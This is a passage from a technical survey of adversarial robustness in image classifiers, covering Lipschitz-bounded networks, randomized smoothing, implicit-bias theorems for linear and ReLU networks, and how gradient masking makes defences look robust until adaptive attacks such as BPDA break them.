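The bound also does not restrict which decisions a network can make. Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 pictures with random labels, and it fitted 99.9% of the labels. With cross-entropy loss, 38.2% of the training pictures were certified at a radius of 36/255, compared with 91% for a loss that rewards large margins. Accuracy on new pictures was 1% in both cases, as expected with random labels.

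Bounding the Lipschitz constant changes how training can reduce the loss. An unconstrained network that already classifies its training images correctly can lower its cross-entropy further by scaling up its scores, without moving any decision boundary. Béthune and colleagues proved that pushing the loss to zero in this way sends the Lipschitz constant to infinity. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot scale up its scores, so a larger margin on a training image guarantees a larger distance to the boundary.

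How large the margins become depends on the loss, and especially on its temperature τ, a number that multiplies the scores before the loss is computed. When τ is large, even a narrow lead brings the loss close to zero, and training gains little by widening it. Béthune and colleagues trained the same small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures:

| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under ℓ2 PGD, 108/255 |
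|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% | 38.8% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 0.5 | 45.0% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 36.9% |

Lowering the temperature raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 2.0% to 30.4%. Accuracy under PGD barely changed, which suggests that the lower temperature mainly made robustness easier to prove. However, PGD may have missed some adversarial examples at τ = 8, so the real improvement in robustness could be larger than PGD accuracy indicates. The best temperature also depends on the radius. Béthune and colleagues therefore recommend comparing architectures over a range of loss settings, since a single run of each can be misleading.

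*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) reports that a 1-Lipschitz architecture designed for robustness reached 85% validation accuracy when trained for accuracy, but had 0% certified accuracy.

### The best certified accuracies

The highest figures from 2025 and 2026 come from BRONet and LipNeXt. Neither trains on adversarial examples, but both use losses designed to widen margins. Lai and colleagues, for example, subtract an offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, then reduce the loss on pictures that already have a comfortable lead. Some versions also train on pictures generated by a diffusion model. All the certified accuracies below are for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255:

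| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated pictures | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% |
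| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% | 41.2% |

At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the best LipNeXt model had a certified accuracy of 22.4%. Networks' ranking can also change with the radius. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, among networks trained without generated images, the older AOL network had a certified accuracy of 49.0%, compared with 45.9% for the best LipNeXt model, though AOL's clean accuracy was only 71.6%.

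The choice of layer accounts for little of the recent progress on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues tested seven types of bounded layer in the same overall architecture, with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Some of that difference may come from depth, because memory limits restricted some versions to two or six of these layers instead of twelve.

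The new loss had an effect of similar size. In a smaller network, replacing cross-entropy with the new loss raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255, and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. Extra data had a larger effect. Adding four million generated images raised BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3%. On ImageNet, starting from an earlier network at 35.3%, the new loss added 1.3 percentage points, a length-preserving pooling step added 0.5, the new layers added another 0.5, and two million generated images then added 3.1.

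Enlarging the network also helps if there is enough training data. Without generated images in the training set, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 73.2% at a radius of 36/255, but lowered it from 45.9% to 43.3% at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy in larger models to overfitting on a small dataset.

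All these comparisons are between bounded networks, so they measure the effect of the choice of layer, not of the bound itself. The cross-entropy run, which used an ordinary loss and no adversarial examples, comes closest to measuring the bound's contribution. Its certificates show that the architecture's intrinsic robustness on CIFAR-10 was at least 62.1% at 36/255 and at least 29.2% at 108/255 (about 0.42). For NERO-Net, the unconstrained architecture that Valentim and colleagues evolved for robustness, it was at most 8.1% at the slightly larger radius of 0.5. The radii and training recipes differ, so the comparison is rough, but it favours the bounded architecture.

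Unlike an unconstrained network, a bounded network cannot undo a change of temperature by rescaling its weights. Even ordinary training therefore involves choosing a temperature, and a standard recipe for bounded networks has to specify it. The recipe also has to specify the pixel scale, because multiplying every pixel value by 255 has much the same effect on the margins as raising the temperature.

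### A guarantee from outside the network

Randomized smoothing gives an ℓ2 certificate for almost any classifier, with no constraint on its layers. The procedure makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that noise leads to the winning class and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The certified radius is

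(σ/2) · (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With σ = 0.5, a vote of 90% to 10% certifies a radius of 0.64. A vote of 60% to 40% certifies 0.127, which is too little for the 36/255 test.

Averaging a network's predictions over noise smooths out sharp changes. Brau and colleagues show that this also gives a Lipschitz certificate, because Ψ⁻¹ of each class's probability is 1/σ-Lipschitz. That constant depends only on the noise, not on the underlying network. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses this on ImageNet to combine a ready-made diffusion model, which removes much of the noise, with a pre-trained classifier.

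Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly, so the procedure estimates them by sampling, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1% and say the procedure takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per picture, while a 1-Lipschitz network needs one.

The underlying architecture still affects the result, since a network that handles noise poorly produces divided votes and small radii. But the certificate applies to the whole voting procedure. Without the noise and the vote, the same network has no guarantee and may have almost no robustness.

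## How architecture shapes robustness under ordinary training

Most architectures place no useful limit on how sensitive a network is to changes in its input, so robustness after standard training depends on which weights the training finds. A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly with many different settings of the weights, and these settings can differ greatly in how far they place the decision boundary from the training points. Gradient descent tends towards some of these settings over others, a tendency called its implicit bias. This bias differs between architectures, so architecture can affect robustness even when training involves no attacks.

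For linear networks and two-layer ReLU networks, there are theorems about which solution training converges to and how robust that solution is. Nobody can yet work out the implicit bias of a modern image classifier.

### The most robust linear classifier

A linear classifier for two classes, labelled +1 and −1, computes the score w·x + b and predicts its sign. For cases where at least one such classifier gets every training point right, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses a result from robust optimisation to identify which of them withstands the largest attack.

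An attacker who adds δ to x changes the score by w·δ. If the norm of δ is at most ε, the worst choice moves the score towards the wrong side by ε‖w‖\*. Here ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w, the largest value that w·u can take when u has norm at most 1. A point x with label y therefore stays correctly classified under every permitted attack exactly when

y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖\*

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no prediction, so one can rescale any separating classifier until the smallest value of y(w·x + b) in the training set is 1. No attack smaller than 1/‖w‖\*, the safe radius, can then change the prediction on any training point. The most robust linear classifier is therefore the one with the smallest dual norm ‖w‖\* among those with y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 at every training point.

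The dual norm is the ℓ2 norm for ℓ2 attacks and the ℓ1 norm for ℓ∞ attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear example uses the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute weights.

Gradient descent finds the ℓ2 version even though the loss has no term for the norm. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, for linearly separable data and the exponential loss exp(−y w·x), gradient descent turns w towards the separating classifier with the smallest ℓ2 norm. This holds for any starting weights, provided the step size stays below a known bound. The weights grow forever, because larger scores always reduce the loss, but their direction converges. Because the loss is exponential, a point whose score is 5 lower than another's has about 150 times as much influence on the update, so late in training the updates come almost entirely from the points closest to the boundary.

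Faghri and colleagues combine the two results to conclude that ordinary gradient descent on a linear model approaches the maximally ℓ2-robust classifier. The same holds for fully connected linear networks with several layers, and for the logistic loss. The theorem omits the offset b, but adding a constant input to the data restores it.

### The same functions, a different solution

A convolutional network slides a set of weights, called a filter, across its input. The version in the theorem is much simpler than a real one, with a one-dimensional input, a single filter as long as the input, wrap-around edges, a final linear layer and no nonlinearity. It can represent every linear function w·x, just as a fully connected linear network can, so any difference in robustness between the two must come from training.

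For the two-layer convolutional network, gradient descent favours the w whose Fourier coefficients have the smallest ℓ1 norm. The Fourier coefficients describe w as a mixture of regular waves, with one coefficient per frequency. Gradient descent favours small weights in the layers, and the architecture determines which w this favours. Convolution multiplies Fourier coefficients, so each coefficient c of w is the product of one coefficient from each layer. If we measure the size of a pair of factors by half the sum of their squared magnitudes, the smallest pair that produces c has size |c|, with each factor of magnitude √|c|. Adding these sizes over all frequencies gives the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients. The same calculation for a two-layer fully connected network gives the ordinary ℓ2 norm of w.

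A small ℓ1 norm in the Fourier domain gives robustness to Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks, in which the attacker may change every Fourier coefficient by up to ε. Faghri and colleagues prove that the two-layer convolutional network approaches the maximally robust classifier for this threat model. The proof assumes linearly separable data, the exponential loss, a suitable step size and convergent iterates, and the result holds for "almost all" datasets. With more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only a point that meets the first-order conditions for an optimum.

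#### A worked example

With two training points, (2, 1) labelled +1 and (−2, −1) labelled −1, the offset is zero by symmetry. Both points then impose the same condition, 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1.

The fully connected network tends towards the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm, w = (0.4, 0.2), which points in the same direction as (2, 1).

For the convolutional network, the two Fourier coefficients of w are (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2. Their absolute values add up to √2 times the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. Equal weights give the smallest sum that satisfies the condition, so w = (1/3, 1/3).

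Each safe radius is 1 divided by the relevant dual norm:

| Attack | Dual norm of w | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(w₁² + w₂²) | 2.236 | 2.121 |
| ℓ∞ | \|w₁\| + \|w₂\| | 1.667 | 1.5 |
| Fourier-ℓ∞ | √2 · max(\|w₁\|, \|w₂\|) | 1.768 | 2.121 |

One entry is easy to check by hand. An ℓ∞ attack of size 1.667 can move (2, 1) to (0.333, −0.667). The fully connected network's score there is 0.4 × 0.333 − 0.2 × 0.667 = 0, so the point is on the decision boundary.

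The fully connected and convolutional networks differ in robustness because of their architecture, since both were trained with the same data, loss and optimiser and without adversarial examples. The fully connected network has the larger safe radius under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, but the convolutional network has the larger one under Fourier-ℓ∞ attacks.

Neither network is the most robust possible under ℓ∞, since the weights (0.5, 0) have a safe radius of 2. A linear model would approach those weights under coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step. Changing the optimiser can also have the same effect as changing the architecture. Sign gradient descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient's entries (up to a common factor), would take the same linear model to (1/3, 1/3), which happens to be the convolutional network's solution. The two solutions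 match because in two dimensions the two relevant norms differ only by a factor of √2.

Faghri and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in synthetic data with more dimensions than training points. For each kind of attack, the optimiser predicted to find a maximally robust linear classifier did so, and the differences between optimisers grew with the number of dimensions per training point. The convolutional network approached its optimum slowly and stopped slightly short of it, perhaps because training ended too soon.

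### Why two-layer ReLU networks end up fragile

In the linear case, implicit bias helps. Adding ReLU units can reverse this. A two-layer ReLU network computes

N(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

where σ is the ReLU function and each term is one hidden neuron. Write θ for all the weights and offsets together. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, studied such networks under gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the network classifies every training point correctly with a low enough exponential or logistic loss, the direction of θ converges to a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of this problem:

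minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point

A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained minimum, though it need not be a minimum, even locally.

This looks like the linear problem, but it minimises the size of the network's parameters. In a linear model, minimising the weights also keeps the boundary far from the data, but in a ReLU network these two goals can conflict.

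Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, illustrate the conflict with d training points in d dimensions. Point i has √d in position i and zeros elsewhere. Half the points have label +1 and half have −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per training point, give every training point a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires:

- In the first network, neuron j has weights 2xⱼ/d and offset −1. The offset keeps it switched off at every training point except its own.
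- In the second network, neuron j has weights xⱼ/d and no offset. Every neuron now sits exactly at its switching point on all the other training points.

The second network has smaller parameters, so it does better on the minimisation problem. But an attacker can switch on all the neurons of the opposite class at once. Each needs only a small push, and the combined perturbation, of length 2√2 (about 2.8), changes the score from +1 to −1. In the first network, no perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes any prediction. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, √d/2 is about 27.7.

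The general theorem covers every KKT point. It assumes that the training points all have length √d, that each class makes up at least a share c of them, and that the points are nearly orthogonal. The last condition limits the number of points m to at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points. Under these assumptions, a single perturbation direction flips the predicted class of every training point. This direction is the sum of all the training points, each multiplied by its label. The attacker subtracts the perturbation from positive points and adds it to negative ones. The required length of the perturbation is of order √(d/(c²m)).

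If m is proportional to d, this length stays bounded as d grows. Yet if all the inner products are at most d/2 in absolute value, some choice of weights lets a two-layer ReLU network with at least m neurons classify every point in the same data correctly and withstand any perturbation of length up to √d/8.

The proof relies on the KKT conditions, which require each neuron's weight vector to be a combination of training points. In neurons that raise the score, positive points enter with a plus sign and negative points with a minus sign, and in neurons that lower it, the signs are reversed. Moving a positive point against the label-weighted sum of the training points therefore never increases the input to any score-raising neuron, and it increases the total output of the score-lowering ones. Because the training points are nearly orthogonal, their contributions cannot cancel. The proof does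 not depend on the network's width or starting weights, so the result also holds for wider networks.

For random training points in 3,072 dimensions, the bound on m allows fewer than ten. Vardi and colleagues ran experiments on larger datasets, with d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 training points. At least 92% of the points had margins close to the smallest in the training set, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of all of those points. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, they trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond normal practice.

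#### Robustness on new data

The theorem covers only the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new points by assuming that the data form k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, all points in a cluster share a label, and each coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of at most 1. The training set can be much larger than d, but it needs at least about k ln²(d) points so that every cluster is represented.

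With high probability, every KKT point then classifies nearly all new data correctly. The same network fails on nearly all new data when an attacker adds or subtracts one fixed vector of length on the order of √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters. A network with the same architecture and at least k neurons could classify the data and withstand perturbations of length √d/8. Good accuracy on ordinary data therefore does not indicate that training has found a robust network.

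The robust network has one neuron for each cluster, with an offset that switches it off outside that cluster. Near a given point, its score therefore responds only to movement along one cluster's direction. The trained network's score responds to movement along all k directions, so an attacker can move the input slightly along each one and the effects add up. Frei and colleagues point out that when the clusters are compact, even a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point would withstand perturbations of order √d.

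An architecture with low intrinsic robustness, R(a, t₀), may therefore still have robust weights that standard training did not reach. The theorems do not establish whether adversarial training would reach them, so R(a, t₁) must be measured separately. When two architectures are compared, the one with the higher R(a, t₀) does not necessarily have the more robust weights available to it.

### Finer labels

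Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, describe how gradient descent trains the hidden neurons in the clustered setting. Starting from very small weights, it turns every score-raising neuron towards the average of the positive cluster centres, and every score-lowering neuron towards the average of the negative ones. This feature averaging separates the two classes, but the network never learns to tell the clusters within a class apart. Its robust accuracy is close to zero once the attack radius reaches the order of √(d/k).

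Unlike the KKT results, this one describes training after a finite number of steps, but it needs stronger assumptions. The centres must be exactly orthogonal, the output weights must stay fixed, and d must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰.

Li and colleagues prove that training with labels that distinguish the clusters prevents averaging. They train a network to identify each point's cluster, then get a two-class answer by adding up the probabilities of the positive clusters and subtracting those of the negative ones. Each neuron aligns with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, the best possible order.

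More detailed labels do not guarantee robustness by themselves. Li and colleagues construct a network that classifies the clusters with very low loss but is still vulnerable to perturbations of order √(d/k), because each neuron mixes its own cluster's centre with those of all the other clusters in the same class. In their setting, robustness comes from the combination of detailed labels and the implicit bias of gradient descent.

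To test the idea on images, Li and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two merged labels and another on the original ten, then combined the second network's outputs into a two-class answer. The network trained on ten labels had higher accuracy under ℓ2 PGD attacks. The same was true on MNIST, where the two classes were odd and even digits. The architecture was the same in each comparison apart from the output layer, so the improvement came from the labels. PGD alone is a fairly weak test, so these results support the theory but don't establish how robust either network is.

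### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, keep the two class labels and change the architecture instead. They replace each ReLU with a polynomial ReLU, or pReLU, whose output for a neuron with weights w is

σ(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between x and w. With p = 3, a neuron whose w is 60 degrees from x outputs a quarter of what it would with the ordinary ReLU.

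This changes what the neurons learn. Early in training, while the weights are still small, each neuron turns towards a weighted mixture of the training points that activate it. With ReLU, these points all have equal weight, so the neuron moves towards the class average. With p = 3 or more, points closer to the neuron's current direction have more weight, so the neuron tends to settle on a single cluster centre.

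The change also weakens the attack that defeats averaging. Min and Vidal scale the data so that cluster centres have length 1 and are orthogonal. Suppose there are ten clusters. In the averaging network, an attacker moves the input by 0.1 along each of the ten cluster directions, with the signs chosen to do harm. The total change in the score is 1, enough to reach the boundary, but the length of the perturbation is only √10 × 0.1, or about 0.32. If the activation cubes its inputs, ten inputs of 0.1 contribute only 0.01 in total. The attacker has to move a long way towards one cluster of the other class instead. For K clusters, the critical ℓ2 radius is:

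| Number of clusters | Averaging network, 1/√K | One neuron per cluster, pReLU, √2/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.316 | 0.707 |
| 20 | 0.224 | 0.707 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.707 |

Min and Vidal constructed the networks with these radii by hand, and in 2024 they conjectured that training would find them. Li and colleagues later proved the ReLU half of the conjecture in a slightly different setting. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the pReLU half for p greater than 2. (A GMM is a Gaussian mixture model, the clustered data described above.) It also showed that the solution is close to the best possible, because at a radius of √2/2, half the distance between two cluster centres, any classifier fails on at least the smaller class's share of the points. The convergence proof assumes a squared loss, equal numbers of training points per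 cluster, small initial weights balanced across the two layers, and tightly packed clusters.

Robustness depends on which activation replaces ReLU. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, two-layer and four-layer ReLU networks, a tanh network and a linear classifier all failed to reach a robust solution, while a pReLU network with p = 3 came close to the optimum.

When Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack rose with p, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot be the whole explanation. Because the hidden activations of the pReLU networks varied along more directions, Min and Vidal suggest that these networks preserved more distinct patterns within each class.

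Gradient masking may also explain pReLU's greater robustness, because a neuron's output and gradient approach zero for almost every input as p grows. But it is probably not the full explanation either, because pReLU remained more robust than ReLU when Min and Vidal tried several types of attack on networks that classify the individual digits.

### From the theorems to deep networks

None of these theorems applies directly to a deep image classifier. The KKT convergence result extends to deeper ReLU networks if they are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the parameters by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. The proofs that KKT points are fragile cover only two-layer networks, and the four-layer experiment is a single case with artificial data.

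The assumptions about the data are also far from realistic. The condition that Frei and colleagues state would require more than a million dimensions for two clusters with a noise level of 1, and natural images do not form nearly orthogonal clusters. The proof methods require these conditions, and the synthetic experiments suggest that the behaviour extends well beyond them, but nobody has shown that it extends to natural images.

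Another difficulty is that most of the results describe endless training. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a nearly minimal case, with two ReLU neurons and two training points at −1 and +1 on a line. The best boundary is at 0, which gives a safe radius of 1. Gradient descent approaches this boundary, but for almost all starting weights the distance to it shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. If the offsets start at zero, the boundary starts at 0 and training first moves it away.

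The boundary's position is a fraction whose numerator approaches a constant and whose denominator grows like ln(t). In about 10% of successful runs, the constant is at least 1, so coming within 0.01 of the optimum requires a denominator of at least 100, which would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps. Smorodinsky and colleagues conclude that the limit gives false reassurance about practical training. That conclusion seems too strong for their own example. If the constant is 1, the safe radius is already 0.9 when the denominator reaches 10, which takes at most a few hundred thousand steps at the step size in their simulations. The slow rate matters more for claims that training finds the exact optimum than for claims that it finds a fairly robust solution.

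The linear theory has a similar gap. Faghri and colleagues attacked published CIFAR-10 models, most of them trained for robustness, with Fourier-ℓ∞ perturbations. At a radius of 20/255, which still looks small to a person, accuracy was almost zero. This result is consistent with the theorem, which identifies the most robust linear classifier but does not guarantee that its safe radius is large. Still, a convolutional architecture alone is not a reason to expect a deep network to resist Fourier attacks.

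The strongest reason to think the ReLU theorems are relevant to deep networks is that they predict two effects that researchers had already found in deep image classifiers. In the theorems, one perturbation works on almost every input, and it works on every network that training might produce because it depends only on the data. In deep image classifiers, a single perturbation can change the predictions on many images, and adversarial examples made for one network often also work on another.

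## Robustness that is really a failed attack

For most deep networks, the reported robust accuracy is only an upper bound obtained from attacks. An architecture can raise this figure by leading training to place the decision boundary further from the images, or by making nearby adversarial examples harder to find. Only the first makes the network more robust, but the reported accuracy doesn't distinguish between them.

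### How a design can hide adversarial examples

PGD and most other white-box attacks fail if the gradient they follow is missing, misleading or too small to use, even when an adversarial example lies well inside the permitted ball. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences with reported white-box robustness, all accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients that ordinary attacks could not use. They built attacks for each of these seven defences and broke six completely and one partly, within the defenders' own threat models. The Mądry network, one of the other two, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

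The simplest failure is a flat loss, whose gradient is zero or rounds to zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, pushes a network's last layer to such extreme values that the gradient becomes unusable in computer arithmetic. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues retested it on 100 images in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022). The same network had 99% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy loss and 0% under APGD with the difference of logits ratio, a loss computed from the network's raw scores.

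Gradients can also be shattered, meaning that they don't exist or point in a useless direction. Suppose a preprocessing step g rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the classifier f receives the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value alone, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is zero almost everywhere. The classifier's mistakes are all still there. Athalye and colleagues get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the picture through g as usual, but computes the gradient as if g did nothing:

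∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇_z f(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The approximation works because g(x) is close to x. It makes each step slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Leaving g out of both the forward and backward passes made the attack much weaker, and completely ineffective against one defence.

A third obstacle is randomness. If a network draws random numbers each time it runs, a gradient computed in one run reflects only that run's draw, and a perturbation that works for that draw may fail on the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EoT), averages the gradient over many draws at each step of the attack.

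Long iterative computation can make gradients vanish or explode even when every operation is smooth. A network that feeds its output back into itself 100 times behaves like a very deep network, and its gradient is a product of 100 factors. A factor of 0.8 at each step shrinks the gradient to about 2 parts in 10 billion of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 enlarges it about 80 million times. To attack defences that clean a picture with such a loop, Athalye and colleagues search only among pictures that the loop leaves unchanged, so they never have to differentiate through it.

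All of these remedies are adaptive attacks, designed for the network under test. A white-box attacker can use any of them, so hiding the gradient does not make a network robust against white-box attacks.

### What the warning signs can show

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, which come first in the table below. The last two signs in the table come from automatic checks that Pintor and colleagues developed for several ways an attack can fail.

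| Sign | Why it suggests a failed attack | What it leaves open when absent |
|---|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat many-step attacks | The longer attack should do better, so it has probably become stuck | Both attacks may fail for the same reason |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can | The black-box attack may be failing too |
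| An attack with no size limit fails on some pictures | The attacker could simply substitute a picture of another class | An attack may work at a huge radius and still miss examples at a small one |
| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss | A working gradient attack should find them more easily | Random changes mostly cancel out, so finding nothing means little |
| A larger radius does not increase success | The larger ball contains the smaller one | Success may increase, but far too slowly |
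| The loss jumps within a tiny distance | The gradient says little about what lies a full step away | A smooth loss can still lead to a dead end |
| The loss is still improving when the attack stops | The attack needed more steps or larger ones | The attack may have settled in a poor local optimum |

When one of these signs appears, it is evidence that the attack is flawed, but it doesn't show how far accuracy would fall under a better one. Pintor and colleagues ran attacks with no size limit on six published robust models, using ten pictures for each model. On every model, the attacks failed on at least two of the ten pictures. They reasonably concluded that the evaluations were unreliable, but the result doesn't show that the models' accuracies at 8/255 (between 47% and 90%) were far too high, because an optimiser can get stuck on a few pictures without changing the measured accuracy much.

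Finding no signs of a failed attack is even weaker evidence. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

Some attacks fail for reasons unrelated to the architecture, such as too few steps or a bug in the code. One published ensemble had 48% robust accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 0% under 100 steps. Pintor and colleagues also found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the attack's last image, even if an earlier one had succeeded. This bug would inflate the measured robustness of an architecture with a bumpy loss more than that of one with a smooth loss, so it could distort a comparison between the two.

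A transfer attack makes its adversarial examples on a substitute network, without using the target's gradients. If the attack fails, the substitute may have been a poor one. One defence compressed pictures as JPEG files before classifying them, and its designers tested it with adversarial examples made against the same network without the compression. When Pintor and colleagues re-tested the defended network, it kept 74% accuracy under that attack. Its accuracy fell to about 1% under an attack that approximated the gradients of the compression and of a second obstructive layer.

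### Two early cases

A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest activations and sets the others to zero. A slight change to the picture can alter which activations are kept, making the output jump. The loss becomes so jagged that its gradient at one point poorly predicts how the loss changes elsewhere. The original evaluation reported substantial robustness, and when Pintor and colleagues repeated it on 100 pictures, they measured 67% robust accuracy. The two APGD attacks lowered this to 35% and 28%. An attack that averaged the gradient over 2,000 noisy copies of the picture, ran for longer and kept the best result lowered it to 9%. Two of the warning signs remained, so the true figure may be even lower.

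Neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) are a more instructive case because a theorem seemed to explain their robustness. A residual network (ResNet) computes each layer's output by adding a correction to the previous layer's output. A neural ODE treats this correction as a rate of change, dx/dt = F(x), and uses a numerical solver to follow the resulting path from input to output.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed a neural ODE block for stability. It links two sets of variables through a weight matrix in one direction and the negative of its transpose in the other. Without the activation function and a small damping term, the system would preserve the combined length of its variables. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any output tolerance δ, there is some input radius within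 which the full block's output changes by at most δ, however long the equation runs. The theorem does not give that radius, so it does not guarantee robustness to perturbations of size 8/255.

In the first measurements, a small ResNet with such a block as its first layer reached 91.57% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 62.35% under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255) after standard training. The ordinary version of the same ResNet reached only 76.29% and 45.24%, even though it was adversarially trained with TRADES.

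Huang and colleagues then varied the solver, using a larger base network for the stabilised block. Euler and RK4 take fixed-length steps, while Dopri5 estimates its error as it runs and adjusts the length of each step.

| Network | Solver | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised block | Euler, fixed steps | 94.41% | 0% | 0% |
| Stabilised block | RK4, fixed steps | 92.06% | 0% | 0% |
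| Stabilised block | Dopri5, adaptive steps | 94.22% | 71.20% | 63.20% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Euler, fixed steps | 87.04% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary neural ODE | Dopri5, adaptive steps | 87.41% | 42.69% | 13.14% |

The stabilised block had no robustness with fixed steps, but with adaptive steps even the ordinary neural ODE appeared to have some. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the changing step lengths disturbing the gradient. Allowing the Dopri5 solver a larger error, which disturbs the step lengths more, raised the stabilised network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 63.87% to 71.20%. Two other attacks succeeded against the adaptive solvers, including SPSA, which uses no gradients.

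Each row of the table comes from a separately trained network, so the rows differ in more than the solver. Still, masking is the much more likely explanation, because the pattern follows the solver so closely and a gradient-free attack succeeded. Huang and colleagues deserve credit for running these tests on their own method.

### A network that passed AutoAttack

AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack partly to catch cases like these, but it does not always catch them. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2025), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier with 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack, both at 8/255.

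They froze the weights of an existing classifier and put a small denoising network in front of it. They then trained only this front end on adversarial examples, for at most one pass over the data, with a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end barely altered the images, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The denoising network consists of ordinary convolutions with a skip connection, which adds the input back to the output and normally helps gradients flow, so one would not expect this design to mask gradients.

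An ordinary ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy under 50-step PGD. With the front end attached, it had 88% accuracy under PGD and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. BPDA, which here ignores the front end when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 0%.

Square Attack also broke this network, reducing its accuracy to 1%. Boytsov and colleagues therefore combined three such networks into an ensemble that picks one at random for every query. Square Attack keeps a change to the input only if it improves the scores, and the random choice makes it hard to tell whether a better score came from the change or from a different network. A similar ensemble of three ordinary ResNet-18s, without front ends, kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, but plain PGD reduced it to 2%.

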